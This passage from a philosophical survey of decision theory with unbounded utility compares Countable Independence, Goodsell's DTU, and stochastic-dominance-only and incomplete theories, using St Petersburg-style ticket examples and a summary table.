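Lehmann's own theory gives up ordinary Independence. Suppose two lottery tickets offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, but losers get a free magazine with one ticket and nothing with the other. Lehmann allows Ruth to be indifferent between the tickets because she is thinking only about Hawaii. Under Countable Independence she could also value Hawaii infinitely more than the magazine, but she would have to prefer the ticket that includes the magazine.

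Accepting Countable Independence makes Ruth give up much of what she would give up by accepting a limit on utility. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that, for any chance above zero, Methuselah would prefer that chance of enough extra years to a guaranteed dollar. Countable Independence forbids this preference unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs think the preference seems fine, and they are even more troubled by similar cases about saving large numbers of people from harm. Allowing infinite values doesn't help Methuselah, and it commits Maggie to giving up the park for the slightest chance of the aquarium.

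### Giving up outcome dominance

Goodsell takes the opposite side and gives up outcome dominance. His theory, DTU, keeps unlimited utility, completeness, transitivity and, for questions with finitely many answers, the sure-thing principle. It also keeps stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of exceeding each level of value and a better chance of exceeding some level. Ruth then prefers X to Y, as she should. She also prefers Y to every possible prize in X, but without outcome dominance this doesn't commit her to preferring Y to X.

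Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent, so no further paradox can follow from them. A version of the theory appeared in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). The proof matters because other philosophers had concluded that unlimited utility requires giving up much more. Arntzenius and colleagues, for example, held that in infinite cases rationality doesn't require people to choose dominant options. Under Goodsell's theory, Ruth can at least keep the rule that a gamble is better if it does better however things turn out.

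DTU also gives up the general sure-thing principle, which applies to questions with infinitely many answers. Goodsell illustrates this with two St Petersburg tickets that depend on the same coin. The count starts at the first toss for the first ticket and at the second toss for the second ticket. Suppose somebody tells Ruth how many tosses it takes to get heads, counting from the second toss.

| Tosses to get heads, leaving out the first toss | Second ticket pays | First ticket pays | First ticket's average |
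|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |

The first ticket is worth 1 more on average than the second, whatever number Ruth hears. But before she hears the number, both tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances, so under DTU she must be indifferent between them.

This makes it hard to take good advice. Russell and Isaacs repeat Frank Arntzenius's argument about a friend who shares Ruth's beliefs and values, learns something she doesn't know, and may tell her only what to choose. Surely she should do what he recommends. But if the dealer adds half a unit to the second ticket, Ruth prefers that ticket and rejects her friend's advice, even though she knows before he looks at the number in the table that he will recommend the first ticket whatever the number is.

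One reply appeals to planning. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* compares these cases with Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded man whom a driver will rescue only if he will pay later, when he no longer has any reason to. Ruth would like to commit herself to ignoring what she learns about the tickets, just as the hitchhiker would like to commit himself to paying. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan. Their objection is too strong, since a theory that helps people choose good plans is still useful. But a commitment to ignore information doesn't explain why that information was misleading.

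DTU also leaves some ordinary-looking gambles without a definite value. Suppose a coin pays n units if it first lands heads on toss n, which gives an expected utility of 2. Ruth must prefer this gamble to any amount below 2, because versions that stop after finitely many tosses have expected utilities as close to 2 as we like. But no gamble with finitely many outcomes pays at least as much in every case, so DTU allows her to prefer the original gamble to a certain 3. Goodsell notes that the natural argument for valuing it at exactly 2 uses the general sure-thing principle. DTU also does not guarantee that if she prefers one gamble to another, she will still prefer it when every prize doubles.

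Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane reject a different premise, that prospects with the same prizes and chances are equally good, because they want to keep the principle that gaining one prospect and losing an equally good one is neither good nor bad. A third ticket shows why the two conflict. It is Goodsell's first ticket with heads and tails swapped on the first toss, so one of the first and third tickets always pays 2 and the other pays twice as much as the second ticket. Suppose Ruth owns two copies of the second ticket and swaps them for the first and third tickets. She gains exactly 2 units however the coin lands, although each ticket she receives has the same prizes and chances as the one she gives up.

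That is a good reason to reconsider the premise, but rejecting it doesn't break the cycle, because outcome dominance still ranks X above Y and Y above X without it. Goodsell thinks the premise is too valuable to give up.

### Leaving gambles unranked

Ruth can treat X and Y as incomparable only if she rejects one of the principles that rank them. The argument for the cycle derives each preference from a principle, without assuming that she can compare every pair of prospects.

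Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explores a theory that does this with stochastic dominance as its only rule. Under this rule, Ruth doesn't prefer Y to a guaranteed 4 units, since Y might yield only 1. Outcome dominance then gives her no reason to prefer Y to X, so the cycle never starts.

The rule works well in some cases where expected utility is undefined. Tarsney considers two options that each have a 45% chance of infinite good and a 45% chance of infinite bad. In the remaining 10% of cases, one option yields 10 and the other 11. Expected utility can't rank them, but the option with 11 stochastically dominates the other.

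On its own, though, the rule doesn't even require Ruth to prefer a 99% chance of a million units to a guaranteed 1 unit. Tarsney argues that it ranks many more options once we account for people's uncertainty about everything else that affects the world's total value. Ruth would then have to be very uncertain about things she can't influence before she could make an easy choice.

Gaps in a ranking can produce strange preferences of their own. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers outcomes that differ in two respects. Suppose Ruth could gain 4 in friendship and lose 2 in health, or gain 4 in health and lose 2 in friendship. For each change, she can't say whether it would be better than staying as she is. An even chance of the two changes gives her an average gain of 1 in each respect.

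Independence, together with some modest principles about averages and improvements, implies that she should prefer this gamble to staying as she is, even though she doesn't prefer either of its outcomes to staying as she is. The gamble has only two outcomes, so this odd result doesn't come from infinity. Anyone who leaves outcomes like these unranked must either accept this result or give up Independence or one of the other principles.

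In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) tries to fill as many gaps as possible. Standard theory can't rank the Pasadena game below the Altadena game, even though Altadena turns out better however the coin lands. Wilkinson shows that earlier extensions of the theory also fail to rank some pairs whose order seems obvious, and proposes a new extension, Invariant Value Theory, that ranks them. It violates Independence, but Wilkinson proves that any theory that keeps Independence for every gamble must violate several other conditions that are, as a group, no less plausible.

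### Comparing the options

| Option | Unlimited utility | Expected utility for finite gambles | Ranks every gamble | Outcome dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on utility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finite expectations only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the gambles it covers |
| Countable Independence | No, but infinite differences are possible | Yes, with lists of numbers | Yes | Yes |
| DTU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
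| Stochastic dominance alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Ignoring the troublesome gambles is the least satisfactory option, because Ruth may have good evidence that she faces one. Relying on stochastic dominance alone avoids the cycle but loses too much ordinary advice. That leaves DTU or some limit on utility, whether or not the limit allows infinite differences. A limit conflicts with the conviction that enough extra life, or enough lives saved, could justify any small risk, while DTU conflicts with the conviction that Ruth should follow advice she already knows a better-informed friend would give.

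The case for a limit is somewhat stronger. Conflicting with a friend's advice is a fault in how Ruth's preferences fit together, while the conviction about small risks depends on judgments about numbers far beyond anyone's experience. But Goodsell's chocolate bar example shows that accepting a limit also has drawbacks, and a person who prefers to accept DTU's oddities doesn't contradict herself.
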